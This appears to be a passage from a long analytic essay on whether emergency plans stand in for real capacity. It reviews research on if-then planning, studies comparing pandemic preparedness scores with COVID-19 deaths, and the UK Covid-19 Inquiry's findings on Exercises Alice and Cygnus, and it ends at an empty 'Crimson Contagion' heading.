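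Estimates from everyday life tend to be smaller. Melum and Martiny-Huenger pooled twelve comparisons, with 2,399 adults, between people who made if-then plans to eat more fruit and vegetables and people who received only encouragement. The planners reported eating about 0.3 of a portion more per day. Self-reports probably overstate the effect. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* cites a review of health behaviour in which planning effects ranged from 0.19 to 0.77 in self-reports and from 0.14 to 0.37 on objective measures. Breitwieser and Reinelt's *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children* (2026), which covers 42 studies and 12,957 participants, found an average effect of 0.31.

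If-then planning has a modest positive effect that has held up across hundreds of tests. The evidence for both routes to substitution has held up far less well.

### A flu clinic and a gym

Milkman, Beshears and colleagues (2011), in *Using Implementation Intentions Prompts to Enhance Influenza Vaccination Rates*, added prompts to a workplace mailing about flu vaccination. Among employees who received no prompt, 33.1% were vaccinated. A prompt to write down a date raised the rate by 1.5 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. A prompt to write down a date and a time raised it by 4.2 points, or roughly one extra vaccination for every 24 people prompted. That is a worthwhile gain from a few printed lines, though most employees still went unvaccinated.

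Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2018), in *The Limits of Simple Implementation Intentions*, tried something similar with 877 gym members. One group chose the days and times they would exercise over the next two weeks, and the other wrote down when they had exercised in the previous two. Planning made no difference to attendance, even though most participants believed that it helps and had clearly taken the task seriously. The estimate was precise enough to rule out all but a small effect.

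The prompt worked for vaccinations but not for exercise. Melum and Martiny-Huenger argue that a calendar entry such as "a run on Thursday at 6pm" is not a proper if-then plan, because six o'clock is easy to miss and going for a run requires preparation. That would explain the gym result, but the flu prompt also asked for a date and time.

The number of chances to act explains the two results better. In the flu trial, the prompts worked at sites that offered vaccination on only one day but not at sites that offered it on several. Somebody who skips the gym on Tuesday can go on Wednesday, whereas an employee who forgets a one-day clinic has lost the chance. *Do Planning Prompts Increase Gym Attendance?* (2019) raises the same possibility. The first minutes of an emergency are like the one-day clinic, since a nurse who sends an infectious patient to the waiting room can't undo the exposure later.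 But the employees knew the date of the clinic, while the nurse doesn't know when the patient will arrive.

### Two versions of the same instruction

Suppose a hospital wants its triage nurses to be ready for the patient with the unfamiliar infection. It could write:

> Staff should remain alert to the risk of imported infections and take appropriate precautions without delay.

Or it could write:

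> If a patient has a fever, ask where they have been in the past three weeks. If they have been abroad, give them a mask and walk them to Room 4 before you finish the form. If Room 4 is occupied, use the office next door and close the door.

Melum and Martiny-Huenger require an if-then plan to have a cue that a person can perceive, an action they can take at once, and a clear link between the two. The first version has none of these. The nurse must judge when to be alert and what to do, so she could agree with the statement and still send the patient to the waiting room. The first version is a general statement of concern, much like a student's intention to take reading more seriously.

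The second version gives the nurse a cue to look for and an action to take, and a tester can check whether she took it. But it depends on guessing correctly what the danger will look like. The nurse will miss a patient who caught the infection locally, or who has a rash but no fever. The hospital could add more cues, but a nurse is unlikely to remember thirty of them. A good threat model helps because it can identify the few signs that staff would see first.

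Changing the wording of a document is not enough, however, because an if-then sentence is an implementation intention only if the people who will act have it in mind. In the experiments, those people had formed the plan themselves or studied one that researchers gave them.

### From individuals to organisations

Most participants in this research had ordinary goals and met their cues soon and often. The epilepsy patients could use their plan every day, which also gave them practice. A nurse with a plan for a rare infection may wait six years for the cue and then see it once. The longest fruit and vegetable study followed people for 24 months, and lunch gives people far more reminders than a rare infection does.

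The participants also had the supplies they needed. The clinic had vaccine and the patients had pills, so people only had to remember and make the effort. Many failures in emergencies have other causes. Alaska, for example, was missing 99% of the dispersant it needed, and wording a plan differently would not have supplied it.

Organisations face an added problem because one person writes the plan and others carry it out. *Promoting the translation of intentions into action by implementation intentions* cites studies in which if-then plans helped groups as well as individuals. That is encouraging for a single team, but a hospital has many teams on changing shifts, and the plan has to reach whichever nurse is on duty.

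The experiments also provide little evidence on whether writing plans uses up resources. Filling in an if-then sentence takes a few minutes, so it could hardly keep anyone from other work. An emergency plan can occupy a department for months, and trials of short prompts can't show what other work goes undone in that time.

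## Pandemic preparedness scores and COVID-19 outcomes

In October 2019, two American organisations published scores for how well 195 countries were prepared for an epidemic. COVID-19 began to spread soon afterwards, so researchers could compare the scores with deaths from the disease in almost every country.

Some studies found that countries with better pandemic preparedness scores had more COVID-19 deaths, some found that they had fewer, and others found no relationship. The results differ mostly because researchers estimated deaths in different ways and compared different sets of countries.

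### How the scores are made

The World Health Organization (WHO) launched the Joint External Evaluation (JEE) after the Ebola epidemic of 2013–16 in West Africa. The JEE is a voluntary review of the capacities that countries need under the International Health Regulations, an agreement on health threats that cross borders. *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases mortality* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes 49 indicators in 19 technical areas, each scored from 1 (no capacity) to 5 (sustainable capacity). The average score across the 96 countries studied was 2.70.

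The JEE gives a country a baseline for measuring its own progress, and more than 60 countries have written national action plans for health security. WHO did not design the JEE for comparing countries, though politicians compare their scores with their neighbours'. Researchers who compare countries mostly use the ReadyScore, an average of scores across the 19 areas, out of 100.

The Global Health Security (GHS) Index ranks countries. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit focused on catastrophic threats, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security developed it with the Economist Intelligence Unit. The 2019 edition has 140 questions in six categories: prevention, detection, response, health system, compliance with international norms, and risk environment. Researchers answer them from public information, often with a yes or no, and convert the answers into a score from 0 to 100.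 The developers invited all 195 governments to check their results, and 16 replied.

Unlike the others, the risk environment category covers things like inequality, infrastructure, how well the government works and whether the public has confidence in it. A health ministry can do little about most of these, and few people would call them preparedness.

The United States came first in the 2019 Global Health Security Index with a score of 83.5, and Britain came second with 77.9. The world average was 40.2. The Index classed every country scoring above about two-thirds of the maximum as "most prepared". Its developers say they intended an inventory of resources and plans, not a prediction of how countries would respond. That describes the method fairly, but "most prepared" sounds like a prediction, and researchers soon tested whether the scores predicted how countries fared.

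Both scores count documents as well as actual capacity, and a written procedure may not work in practice, as the study of urgent calls to health departments showed. The scores are also closely correlated (0.82), so a fault in one is likely to affect the other.

### The first comparisons

Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found that countries with higher preparedness scores tended to have more COVID-19 deaths per million up to 1 July 2020. The correlation (r, which runs from −1 to +1) was +0.31 for the GHS Index and +0.37 for the ReadyScore. If a high score meant that a country was ready, the correlation should have been negative.

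Age accounted for much of this. When the researchers adjusted for the share of people aged 65 and over, neither score predicted deaths, while each extra percentage point in that share was associated with about 10% more deaths. Rich countries have high scores and old populations, and COVID-19 was far more dangerous to older people.

Haider and colleagues also examined how quickly countries found their first case. By 20 February 2020, 26 countries outside China had reported one. Air travel from Chinese cities with outbreaks predicted the timing fairly well, and adding the preparedness scores improved the prediction very little. But the analysis covered only countries that had found a case, so it left out any that had cases and missed them, which is the failure a detection score should predict.

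*The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) ranked 36 mostly wealthy countries by their reported cases, deaths, tests and recoveries on 15 May 2020. Countries that ranked higher on the Index tended to rank lower on performance, with a rank correlation of −0.41. New Zealand, 35th in the world on the Index, performed best. The United States ranked 32nd on performance and Britain 35th.

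Some of the recovery data are plainly wrong. New Zealand's recovery rate is 124%, and Norway's is 0.39% even though fewer than 3% of its known cases had died. Norway presumably kept few records of recoveries, but the low figure counts against it in the ranking. Correcting the recovery figures would not have brought the Index into line with outcomes, since Britain also came 33rd on deaths alone.

The date on which deaths are counted matters more. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the larger European Union countries and Britain. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores had higher death rates (r = +0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 countries with higher scores had lower death rates (r = −0.55). A researcher could have reported any of these three results by choosing a different cutoff date. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle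 of whether highly developed countries fared worse* (2022) notes that the Index failed most of its published tests. Part of the explanation is that most researchers chose early dates.

### What the Lancet study found about trust

The most thorough null result comes from *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022), published in the Lancet. It covered 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021, using data from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), an American research institute that estimates how many infections and deaths official figures missed.

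The team studied infections per person separately from the infection-fatality ratio, the share of infected people who died. A country can be good at preventing infections but bad at treating them, or the reverse, and total deaths don't show which.

The researchers then tried to remove advantages that had little to do with the response. For infections, they estimated the rate each country would have had with world-average seasonality, altitude, population density, income per person and likely earlier exposure to related viruses. For the fatality ratio, they adjusted for age and then for a longer list that included income, body mass, smoking, air pollution, lung disease and cancer. Age alone explained 47% of the variation in the fatality ratio.

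Finally, they tested the standardised figures against 28 measures, one at a time. They set a strict threshold for significance because so many tests would usually produce a false positive or two. None of the preparedness measures (the JEE, the GHS Index and their components) or measures of health-care capacity had a meaningful association with infections or the fatality ratio.

Countries had fewer COVID-19 infections where more people said that most people can be trusted, and where people trusted the government more. Less corrupt countries also had fewer infections, but this association was smaller. If these associations were causal, raising trust between people to at least Denmark's level in every country would have reduced infections worldwide by 40%, and doing the same for trust in government would have reduced them by 13%.

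Trust may have reduced infections by changing how people behaved. People who trust the authorities may be more willing to keep their distance, and people who trust each other may expect their neighbours to do the same. Trust had no association with the fatality ratio, as one would expect if it influenced behaviour more than treatment. In middle- and high-income countries, more trust also went with higher vaccination rates, but vaccines can't fully explain the association with infections, which was already present in the first ten months, before vaccines were widely available.

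The 40% figure is still very uncertain. Trust between people is highest where inequality and corruption are low, so it may partly be a proxy for a society that works well in general. Nobody knows how a government would raise trust to Denmark's level, or whether trust produced that way would have the same effect. The standard factors also left 61% of the variation in infections unexplained, so unmeasured causes could account for much of it.

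The two-stage method is biased towards finding no association between preparedness scores and outcomes. Richer countries tend to have higher scores, and the first stage attributes to income any benefit that comes from income and preparedness together. But low corruption also goes with high income, and its association with outcomes remained after the same adjustment.

Bollyky and colleagues concluded that a high preparedness score was neither sufficient nor necessary for success. They cited Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic as examples of countries with low scores and good results.

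### Missing deaths and older populations

A simple comparison of reported deaths puts high-scoring countries at a disadvantage because they have more old people and count more of their dead. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, compared official counts with IHME's estimates. High-income countries had recorded about 75% of their estimated COVID-19 deaths up to the end of 2021, and sub-Saharan Africa about 9%. Laboratories that confirm causes of death raise both a country's preparedness score and its number of reported deaths.

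An earlier study tried to correct for both problems. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, started from excess mortality, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier years, whatever the recorded cause. They then divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if people of each age had died of COVID-19 at the American rate. The result is the comparative mortality ratio (CMR):

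CMR = D ÷ Σᵢ (uᵢ × pᵢ)

D is the country's excess deaths, pᵢ is its population in age group i, and uᵢ is the American COVID-19 death rate in that age group. A ratio of 1 means the country had as many excess deaths as the American rates would predict for its population, and a ratio of 2 means it had twice as many.

Two hypothetical countries have 10 million people each. The one with the older population has a high preparedness score, and the one with the younger population has a low score. In this example, the American rates are 1 death per 1,000 people under 65 and 13 per 1,000 people aged 65 and over.

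| | Older country, high score | Younger country, low score |
|---|---|---|
| People under 65 | 8,000,000 | 9,700,000 |
| People aged 65 and over | 2,000,000 | 300,000 |
| Reported COVID-19 deaths | 22,000 | 2,000 |
| Excess deaths | 25,500 | 20,400 |
| Deaths expected at American rates | 8,000 + 26,000 = 34,000 | 9,700 + 3,900 = 13,600 |
| Comparative mortality ratio | 25,500 ÷ 34,000 = 0.75 | 20,400 ÷ 13,600 = 1.5 |

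The older country did eleven times worse than the younger one on reported deaths, but only 25% worse on excess deaths. After adjustment for age, the younger country's mortality was twice that of the older country, which had the higher preparedness score.

In the real data, the correlation between the GHS Index and excess mortality across 183 countries was +0.11 before adjusting for age, which could have been chance, and −0.39 after. With income per person held constant, a score 5 points higher was associated with a mortality ratio 0.21 lower. A 25-point gap would therefore correspond to a difference of about 1, which is large compared with the world average of 1.79.

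Research that uses official counts still finds the older pattern. Lee and colleagues found that countries with higher JEE scores tended to have reported more infections per million by July 2021. The scores had no association with the share of known cases who died. The researchers suggest that better laboratories may simply have detected more infections.

Lee and colleagues also found that countries with higher JEE scores had fewer deaths from influenza and pneumonia. This would fit Clarke's theory, since these are familiar diseases. But wealth is an obvious alternative explanation. They adjusted for factors such as age and urbanisation but not for income, and rich countries have better care for pneumonia regardless of their emergency plans.

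### The choice of death estimates

In the 2023 study, the association between the Index and lower mortality depended on IHME's figures. When Ledesma and colleagues repeated the analysis with excess mortality estimates from either WHO or The Economist, the association disappeared. The income-adjusted change in the ratio for a 5-point increase in the Index was +0.07 with WHO's estimates and +0.01 with The Economist's, and neither differed clearly from zero. Only the risk environment category was still associated with lower mortality.

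The three sets of estimates differ most for countries where few deaths are registered. For countries that scored below 40, IHME's estimates are generally two to three times WHO's. In the invented example, halving the younger country's excess deaths would lower its ratio from 1.5 to 0.75, the same as the older country's. Dividing them by three would lower it to 0.5, making the younger country look better. The choice of estimates for low-scoring countries can therefore change whether preparedness appears to have worked.

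Ledesma and colleagues prefer IHME's figures because the other two sets follow reported COVID-19 deaths more closely, and poor countries report too few. They cite a study in Zambia that tested the bodies of the dead and found about ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as the official count. The study gives good reason to distrust official counts, but it doesn't establish that IHME's model estimates the missing deaths correctly. For almost all countries in sub-Saharan Africa and Asia, all three sets rely on statistical models, so a correlation with their estimates can partly reflect the modellers' assumptions.

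The age adjustment has a similar weakness. Using any of 21 other countries as the reference instead of the United States barely changed the ratios, but all 21 were in Europe, North America or north-east Asia. Some evidence suggests that the risk of death rises less steeply with age in poorer countries. If so, American rates would predict too few deaths among younger people there, and those countries would seem to have performed worse than they did.

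Three of the researchers worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which publishes the Index, and another, Jennifer Nuzzo of Brown University, had helped lead the project. They thanked the Index team for its help but declared no competing interests. These ties don't make the result wrong, and the researchers published the failed replication themselves. But they wrote in the abstract that the analysis "confirms" the benefit of preparedness, which is too strong for a finding that holds with only one of three sets of death estimates.

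The 2024 study has the same limitation, since its corrected death counts also came from IHME and its authors included Nuzzo and a researcher at the Nuclear Threat Initiative. After corrections for undercounting and age, a 10% higher GHS Index score was associated with a death rate about 16% lower 100 days into a country's epidemic and about 10% lower at 300 days. JEE scores had a somewhat stronger association.

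Bollyky and colleagues also used IHME's estimates and found no association with preparedness scores, so the source of the death estimates can't explain every disagreement. They looked at infections and fatality separately, whereas excess mortality also includes people who died because hospitals were full or closed to them. Health systems with spare capacity may have prevented some of those deaths. Bollyky and colleagues also adjusted for many more characteristics of each country, and their two-stage method shrinks associations with anything related to income.

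### Plans, exercises and effective government

The overall score combines items that relate to mortality in very different ways. In the 2023 study, Ledesma and colleagues also correlated each item with the comparative mortality ratio. The last column below gives the income-adjusted change in the ratio for each 5-point increase in the item's score, with the margin of error.

| Item in the GHS Index | Correlation with mortality ratio | Change per 5 points, adjusted for income |
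|---|---|---|
| National public health emergency plan | −0.23 | −0.05 (−0.11 to 0.01) |
| Exercising response plans | −0.12 | −0.11 (−0.29 to 0.06) |
| Emergency response operation | −0.03 | −0.06 (−0.16 to 0.04) |
| Epidemiology workforce | −0.11 | −0.07 (−0.15 to 0.01) |
| Capacity of clinics and hospitals | −0.41 | −0.10 (−0.20 to 0.00) |
| Public confidence in government | −0.37 | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) |
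| Government effectiveness | −0.60 | −0.21 (−0.32 to −0.10) |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Having a national plan shares about 5% of its variation with mortality, while government effectiveness, which reflects how well a government makes and carries out policy in general, shares 36%. Mortality was therefore much more closely associated with government effectiveness than with having a plan for this kind of emergency. After the adjustment for income, the association between having a plan and mortality could easily be due to chance.

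The table does not show that exercises were useless, although their correlation was only −0.12 and not statistically significant. After adjusting for income, the estimate for exercising plans is twice as large as the estimate for having one, but its margin of error is wide enough to include both a substantial benefit and a small harm.

The exercise item is also a poor measure of exercising because, like the rest of the Index, it relies on public records. A ministry that rehearses every year but keeps the reports confidential may get no credit, while one that publicises a single easy exercise may get some. Neither score would show whether anyone fixed the problems that the exercise revealed. The item on emergency operations has a similar weakness. Unlike the 7-1-7 target, which sets time limits for detecting, reporting and responding to outbreaks, it doesn't measure how fast a country acts.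 The weak correlations for these two items therefore provide little evidence about whether the capacities save lives.

One item correlated in the wrong direction. Countries that had completed and published a JEE, or a similar review of their veterinary services, had slightly higher mortality ratios (r = +0.17). The association nearly vanished after the adjustment for income, which suggests that it arose because these countries were poorer, rather than because the reviews had distracted officials from real preparation.

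The findings on government and trust are unsettled. Bollyky and colleagues also found no significant association between government effectiveness and infections or fatality. Ledesma and colleagues found that public confidence in government was associated with lower mortality, but trust in medical and health advice was not after they adjusted for income. The two teams used different surveys and outcomes. Both found that some quality of government or society mattered more than emergency plans, but they disagree about which one.

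### Comparing similar countries

Researchers call wealth a confounder because it can influence both a country's preparedness score and its COVID-19 mortality. Rich countries can afford laboratories and officials with time to write plans, which can raise their scores. They also have better hospitals, more space at home and more jobs that people can do remotely, which could lower mortality even if the plans had no effect.

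*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined this in 59 countries with complete monthly death records from 2015 to 2024. For each country, the study projected the 2015–19 trend forward and calculated how far actual deaths exceeded that projection. Because the records were complete, it didn't need a model to estimate unregistered deaths, so the main objection to the two studies by Ledesma and colleagues doesn't apply.

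Across all 59 countries, higher GHS Index scores were associated with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. When the researchers analysed advanced and emerging market economies separately, the association weakened in both groups and was not statistically significant in most years. Advanced economies scored 57.9 on average and emerging ones 47.4, so the overall correlation mostly reflected the difference between the two groups.

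Six invented countries show how this can happen. Each group's average score and average excess mortality are close to the values that Jang and colleagues report or predict for that group.

| Country | Index score | Excess mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced A | 49 | 10% |
| Advanced B | 58 | 16% |
| Advanced C | 67 | 10% |
| Emerging D | 38 | 26% |
| Emerging E | 47 | 32% |
| Emerging F | 56 | 26% |

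The correlation between score and excess mortality is exactly zero among the three advanced economies, where C scored 18 points more than A and had the same excess mortality. It is also zero among the emerging economies, but it is −0.56 across all six countries. Nothing in the table suggests that D's mortality would fall if it raised its score to F's level, although a researcher who fitted one line through all six countries would conclude that 10 extra points lower excess mortality by about 5 percentage points.

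Splitting the sample leaves each group with fewer countries and a narrower range of scores, so a real but modest effect could fail to reach significance in both. The sample also consists mostly of richer countries, because poorer ones rarely have ten years of complete monthly records. Extra laboratories might save more lives in a country that has almost none.

Jang and colleagues suggest that capacity may matter up to a threshold and add little beyond it. Their data are compatible with that, but equally compatible with wealth explaining the whole pattern. In their 2021 model, which included all six categories of the Index and economic status, early detection and risk environment were the two categories significantly associated with lower mortality. Early detection is an emergency capacity, so this is one of the better pieces of evidence in the literature that preparedness helps. However,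 the result comes from one year and 59 countries, and the categories overlap enough that their effects are hard to separate.

The 2024 study by Ledesma and colleagues gives another reason not to attribute everything to wealth. They divided countries into four income groups and compared GHS Index scores with age-adjusted death rates before vaccines. In every group, countries with higher scores tended to have lower death rates, by 9% to 22% for each 10% increase in the score. None of the four results was statistically significant on its own, but if wealth were the only explanation, one would expect at least some of the associations to disappear or reverse. However, all four results rely on IHME's estimates, so they could share the same error.

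Across 145 non-island countries and territories, higher Index scores were associated with lower age-adjusted excess mortality, with a correlation of −0.53. Across 49 islands, the correlation was only −0.17, which could have been due to chance. Islands had slightly lower scores on average but less than half the excess mortality. Many islands could close their borders and keep the virus out for months, so weaknesses in their hospitals and laboratories mattered less.

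The Index gave no credit for this advantage. Countries lost points if they had recently restricted trade or travel because of a disease, which the Index's makers considered a breach of good international practice. New Zealand, Australia and Iceland were among the countries with the lowest mortality ratios in the 2023 study. Leaving islands out makes the Index look better, but the −0.53 comes from the same family of modelled estimates as IHME's other figures, so it doesn't settle the dispute over unregistered deaths.

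### Are the capacities necessary?

Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, defend the scores, partly by criticising the early studies. Official counts were unreliable, and total deaths on one date don't show that a country did well in the first wave and badly in the third. They also leave out the economic and social damage that governments were trying to limit. These are good reasons to discount the first results, but they also apply to the studies favourable to the scores.

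They mainly argue that the scores identify gaps in capacities that are "necessary, but not sufficient" for a good response. Leaders also have to use those capacities, and the public has to listen to them, but the scores measure little of this. Think Global Health, an online publication of the Council on Foreign Relations, had made a similar point in June 2020, describing the JEE and the Index as tools for finding gaps and attracting money to fill them.

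By this account, a high score does not show that a country is ready. The United States had the highest score in the world, but 40 of the 57 high-income countries in the 2023 study had lower mortality ratios. Ledesma and colleagues blame differing state strategies, mixed messages from officials, and early rules that delayed testing even though the country had laboratories.

Bollyky and colleagues named three countries that did well without the capacities, which is evidence against the claim that the capacities are necessary. Defenders of the claim can reply that deaths in Burundi are largely a modeller's estimate, and that the Philippines and the Dominican Republic had the advantage of being on islands. They can also say, as Bollyky and colleagues accept, that laboratories might matter more against a different disease. These replies are reasonable, but they only explain away the counterexamples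 and provide no evidence that the capacities were necessary against COVID-19.

Stoto and colleagues also overstate their best evidence when they write that the 2023 study found the risk environment category to be the strongest predictor after controlling for the other five. That study, by Ledesma and colleagues, analysed each category separately and adjusted only for income, so it can't show what the traditional preparedness categories add after controlling for how well a country is governed. The later analysis by Jang and colleagues comes closer to showing this, and in it only early detection still predicted outcomes.

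Supporters of the Index tend to treat the evidence unevenly. When early correlations linked higher scores to worse outcomes, they replied that nobody had intended the scores to predict outcomes. The 2023 study then presented a later correlation in the expected direction as proof that preparedness works, while repeating in its conclusion that the Index was not a predictive model. If the Index can't be judged by the early correlations because it was never meant to predict deaths, it can't be judged by the later one either.

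One practical argument for the scores holds whether or not they correlate with COVID-19 outcomes. Stoto and colleagues point out that countries can't hold one another accountable for good leadership or public trust, but they can ask whether a laboratory exists. A donor deciding where to pay for a laboratory needs that information, even if it does little to predict which countries will cope best in the next pandemic. But if a score covers only what outsiders can easily verify, officials have a reason to improve whatever the assessors check, a problem Power described in auditing.

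Some aspects of leadership can be tested in advance, though a future president's judgement can't. For example, an assessor can give a health ministry a realistic report of an unknown illness and time how long it takes someone to authorise testing. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the international handling of COVID-19, asked for measures of this kind to show where coordination and decisions are likely to fail under stress.

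## Disasters that had been foreseen and rehearsed

Britain ranked second in the 2019 Global Health Security Index, which matched general opinion. Heather Hallett, a former judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, writes in *Module 1 report* (2024) that people in Britain and abroad widely believed the country was among the best prepared in the world for a pandemic. She concluded that it was ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency.

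British officials had been rehearsing epidemics since 2003, whereas Alaska's regulators had only a two-page scenario before the Exxon Valdez spill. Because the Inquiry can compel witnesses and documents, readers of its report can trace a finding from the exercise that produced it to the point where work on it stopped.

### The same findings from 2003 onwards

SARS, a severe disease caused by a coronavirus, spread to many countries in 2002 and 2003. After Britain confirmed its first infection, officials held Exercise Shipshape in June 2003. Participants raised contact tracing, quarantine, protective equipment, spare hospital capacity and a strategy for care homes, all of which caused trouble in 2020. A Scottish exercise the next year reached similar conclusions and added that Scotland's many communicable disease plans needed streamlining. In 2005 the Health Protection Agency reported that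 countries with large SARS outbreaks had controlled them with contact tracing and isolation, even without a rapid test, a vaccine or an effective treatment.

Real outbreaks gave the government little reason to hurry. Britain had one confirmed SARS infection and later three Ebola cases, and the 2009 swine flu pandemic was mild. An official review praised the swine flu response but warned that a more severe pandemic would probably have overwhelmed public health staff sooner. Hallett thinks the episode gave ministers and officials a false sense of security.

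New capacity did follow one exercise fairly quickly. In March 2015 four hospital centres rehearsed for Ebola and were confident that they could take one patient, but foresaw serious problems with several at once. Soon afterwards the health service set up a programme for dangerous infections and commissioned four centres for airborne ones, with two beds each. Hallett calls this a notable success for small outbreaks. The Ebola epidemic was still under way, so the new capacity can't be attributed to the exercise alone, and eight beds would be too few in a pandemic.

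### Exercise Alice

In February 2016 health officials met in London for Exercise Alice, to rehearse their response to an outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a deadly coronavirus disease. The scenario began with three patients and grew to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 contacts. Participants asked how South Korea had handled its MERS outbreak the year before, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. They discussed whether to ask people to isolate or force them to, and whether hotels could house them.

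They agreed on 12 actions. These included writing a briefing paper on South Korea, comparing the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation, and developing a procedure for diagnosing MERS, with a plan for increasing the number of tests. The Department of Health was supposed to assign each action to someone but never did. Its most senior civil servant told the Inquiry that the department had partly pursued some of the actions. Officials never completed the South Korean paper or the work on quarantine. The department had also paused a separate project on quarantine in East Asia during what it called a "workload prioritisation exercise", and had not resumed it by 2020.

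The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (2026) examines the systems Britain had when COVID-19 arrived. According to Hits Radio's summary of the findings, *UK Covid Inquiry*, Britain had a reliable test in January 2020 but too little coordinated laboratory capacity. By March it had temporarily stopped widespread community testing, and policymakers then had little information about how fast the virus was spreading.

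Completing the Alice actions might not have prevented this. Ben Dyson, speaking for the health department, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that the need for more testing capacity was clearly one of the lessons. But he said that MERS is less infectious than COVID-19, and that the exercise report contained nothing about testing on an industrial scale. This defence is reasonable, because a plan designed for 650 contacts would soon have been too small.

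This defence is incomplete, because anyone writing even a modest plan would have had to ask which other laboratories could help. Officials could then have argued about using private laboratories four years earlier than they did. In January 2017 Public Health England, the agency responsible for testing, said that it was unlikely to turn to private laboratories, though it didn't rule this out. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when COVID-19 arrived, told the Inquiry that the agency had refused to use them even when the need was obvious.

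### Exercise Cygnus

In Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, more than 950 people from government departments, the health service, local emergency partnerships and prisons spent three days rehearsing the response to an influenza pandemic. The scenario opened in the seventh week of the pandemic, with up to half the population affected and 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths.

The official report listed 22 detailed lessons and concluded that Britain's plans, policies and capability could not cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic. The health service, social care and the services that deal with the dead had too little spare capacity. Hospitals planned to move patients into care homes, which would need a great deal of support to take them. Participants also relied on their memories of swine flu instead of consulting the plans. They drew on shared experience, as defenders of planning would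 expect, but that experience was of a mild pandemic.

Some of the most useful ideas were dropped within six months. At its last meeting, in February 2017, a ministerial committee agreed to consider asking non-essential workers to stay at home, to plan for several kinds of pandemic, and to study more radical ways of controlling transmission. Nobody at the meeting mentioned the main conclusion of Cygnus. Ministers then set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, but its April 2017 work plan left out all three ideas.

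The Board was supposed to finish by early 2018. In August 2017 Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat, warned that the programme lacked resources. In April 2018 ministers extended the deadline by a year. The Board held no meetings between November 2018 and November 2019, and after that did not meet until 23 January 2020.

A government progress table from June 2020 listed 14 of the 22 lessons as incomplete, so probably no more than eight were complete when the virus reached Britain. Scotland's figures showed 14 complete and eight incomplete, but the Scottish government still had to expand social care capacity, check that protective masks fitted their wearers, and update its pandemic guidance. A completion rate counts every lesson equally, so a government can reach 64% and still have most of the expensive work left to do.

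The completed work proved useful. Officials had drafted an emergency bill for an influenza pandemic, and this became the basis of the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed in under a week in March 2020. Officials had also done some of the work on managing excess deaths.

The unfinished work from Cygnus included planning for extra capacity in health and social care. *No Protective Ring Around the Care Homes* (The System on Trial, 2026), a critical blog post on the Inquiry's later report about social care, gives the Inquiry's count of more than 43,000 care home deaths involving COVID-19 between March 2020 and July 2022. Until mid-April 2020, no policy required hospitals to test or isolate patients before discharging them to care homes. Nobody can say how many of those who died would have lived if officials had finished the Cygnus work. It mainly concerned whether care homes could take more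 patients, while the danger in 2020 was that those patients might be infectious.

Implementing all 22 lessons would still have left a large gap. The Cygnus scenario started too late for participants to practise stopping the virus early. According to Hallett, no exercise in any of the four nations had covered mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown. Nobody had combined the two 2016 exercises by asking how Britain would slow a new disease as unfamiliar as MERS and as widespread as influenza.

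### Why so little happened

Hallett blames bureaucracy, shortages of staff and money, and the loss of knowledge when officials changed jobs. She says secrecy may also have been a cause. Local government leaders obtained the Cygnus report only after another organisation went to court in 2020, and first heard of Alice in 2022. The head of their association said knowing about the quarantine discussions would have changed local planning.

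Her criticism of bureaucracy bears most directly on whether documents can replace capacity. She found that leaders had let lengthy documents, plans and guidance multiply without building the infrastructure for an outbreak. She wrote that exercises and their reports "became an end in themselves". Her findings closely match Clarke's and Power's theories.

This is strong evidence that Britain had many planning documents and little infrastructure, but only weak evidence that the documents caused the shortage. Laboratories cost far more than guidance, so officials might not have built any even if they had written fewer plans.

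Hancock's testimony comes closer to showing substitution. He became health secretary in July 2018, and told the Inquiry that hearing about Cygnus and the Board had reassured him, because there was "a resourced structure to make it happen". A few months after he took office, the Board stopped meeting for a year. Substitution would work this way, with a minister taking a programme's existence as a sign that the work was getting done. But Hancock had an obvious interest in saying that others had reassured him, and he did not say what he would otherwise have funded.

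The other major explanation is that Operation Yellowhammer, the government's planning for leaving the European Union without a deal, displaced pandemic planning. In January 2019 the emergency planning secretariat paused everything except this work and a few essential activities. Northern Ireland suspended its work on pandemic capacity in health and social care for the whole year, and Scotland's pandemic board did not meet from November 2018 to June 2019.

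Former ministers told the Inquiry that Yellowhammer had also helped. Oliver Dowden, a former Cabinet Office minister, said it made the country "match fit" because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff whom it could move to the pandemic response. Michael Gove agreed. The Inquiry also heard that the government had larger stocks of critical medicines, understood its supply chains better and had closer contacts with industry. Dowden and Gove were in government during the work, and nobody has measured what the extra staff achieved in 2020. Still, their argument is plausible, and the benefits they describe were mostly people, supplies and contacts that could be used in either emergency.

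Yellowhammer, the planning for a no-deal exit, can't account for most of the Board's delay. That work expanded in late 2018, more than a year after Hammond warned about resources and after the first deadline had passed. Hallett concluded that the Board would have finished late even without Yellowhammer.

### Crimson Contagion

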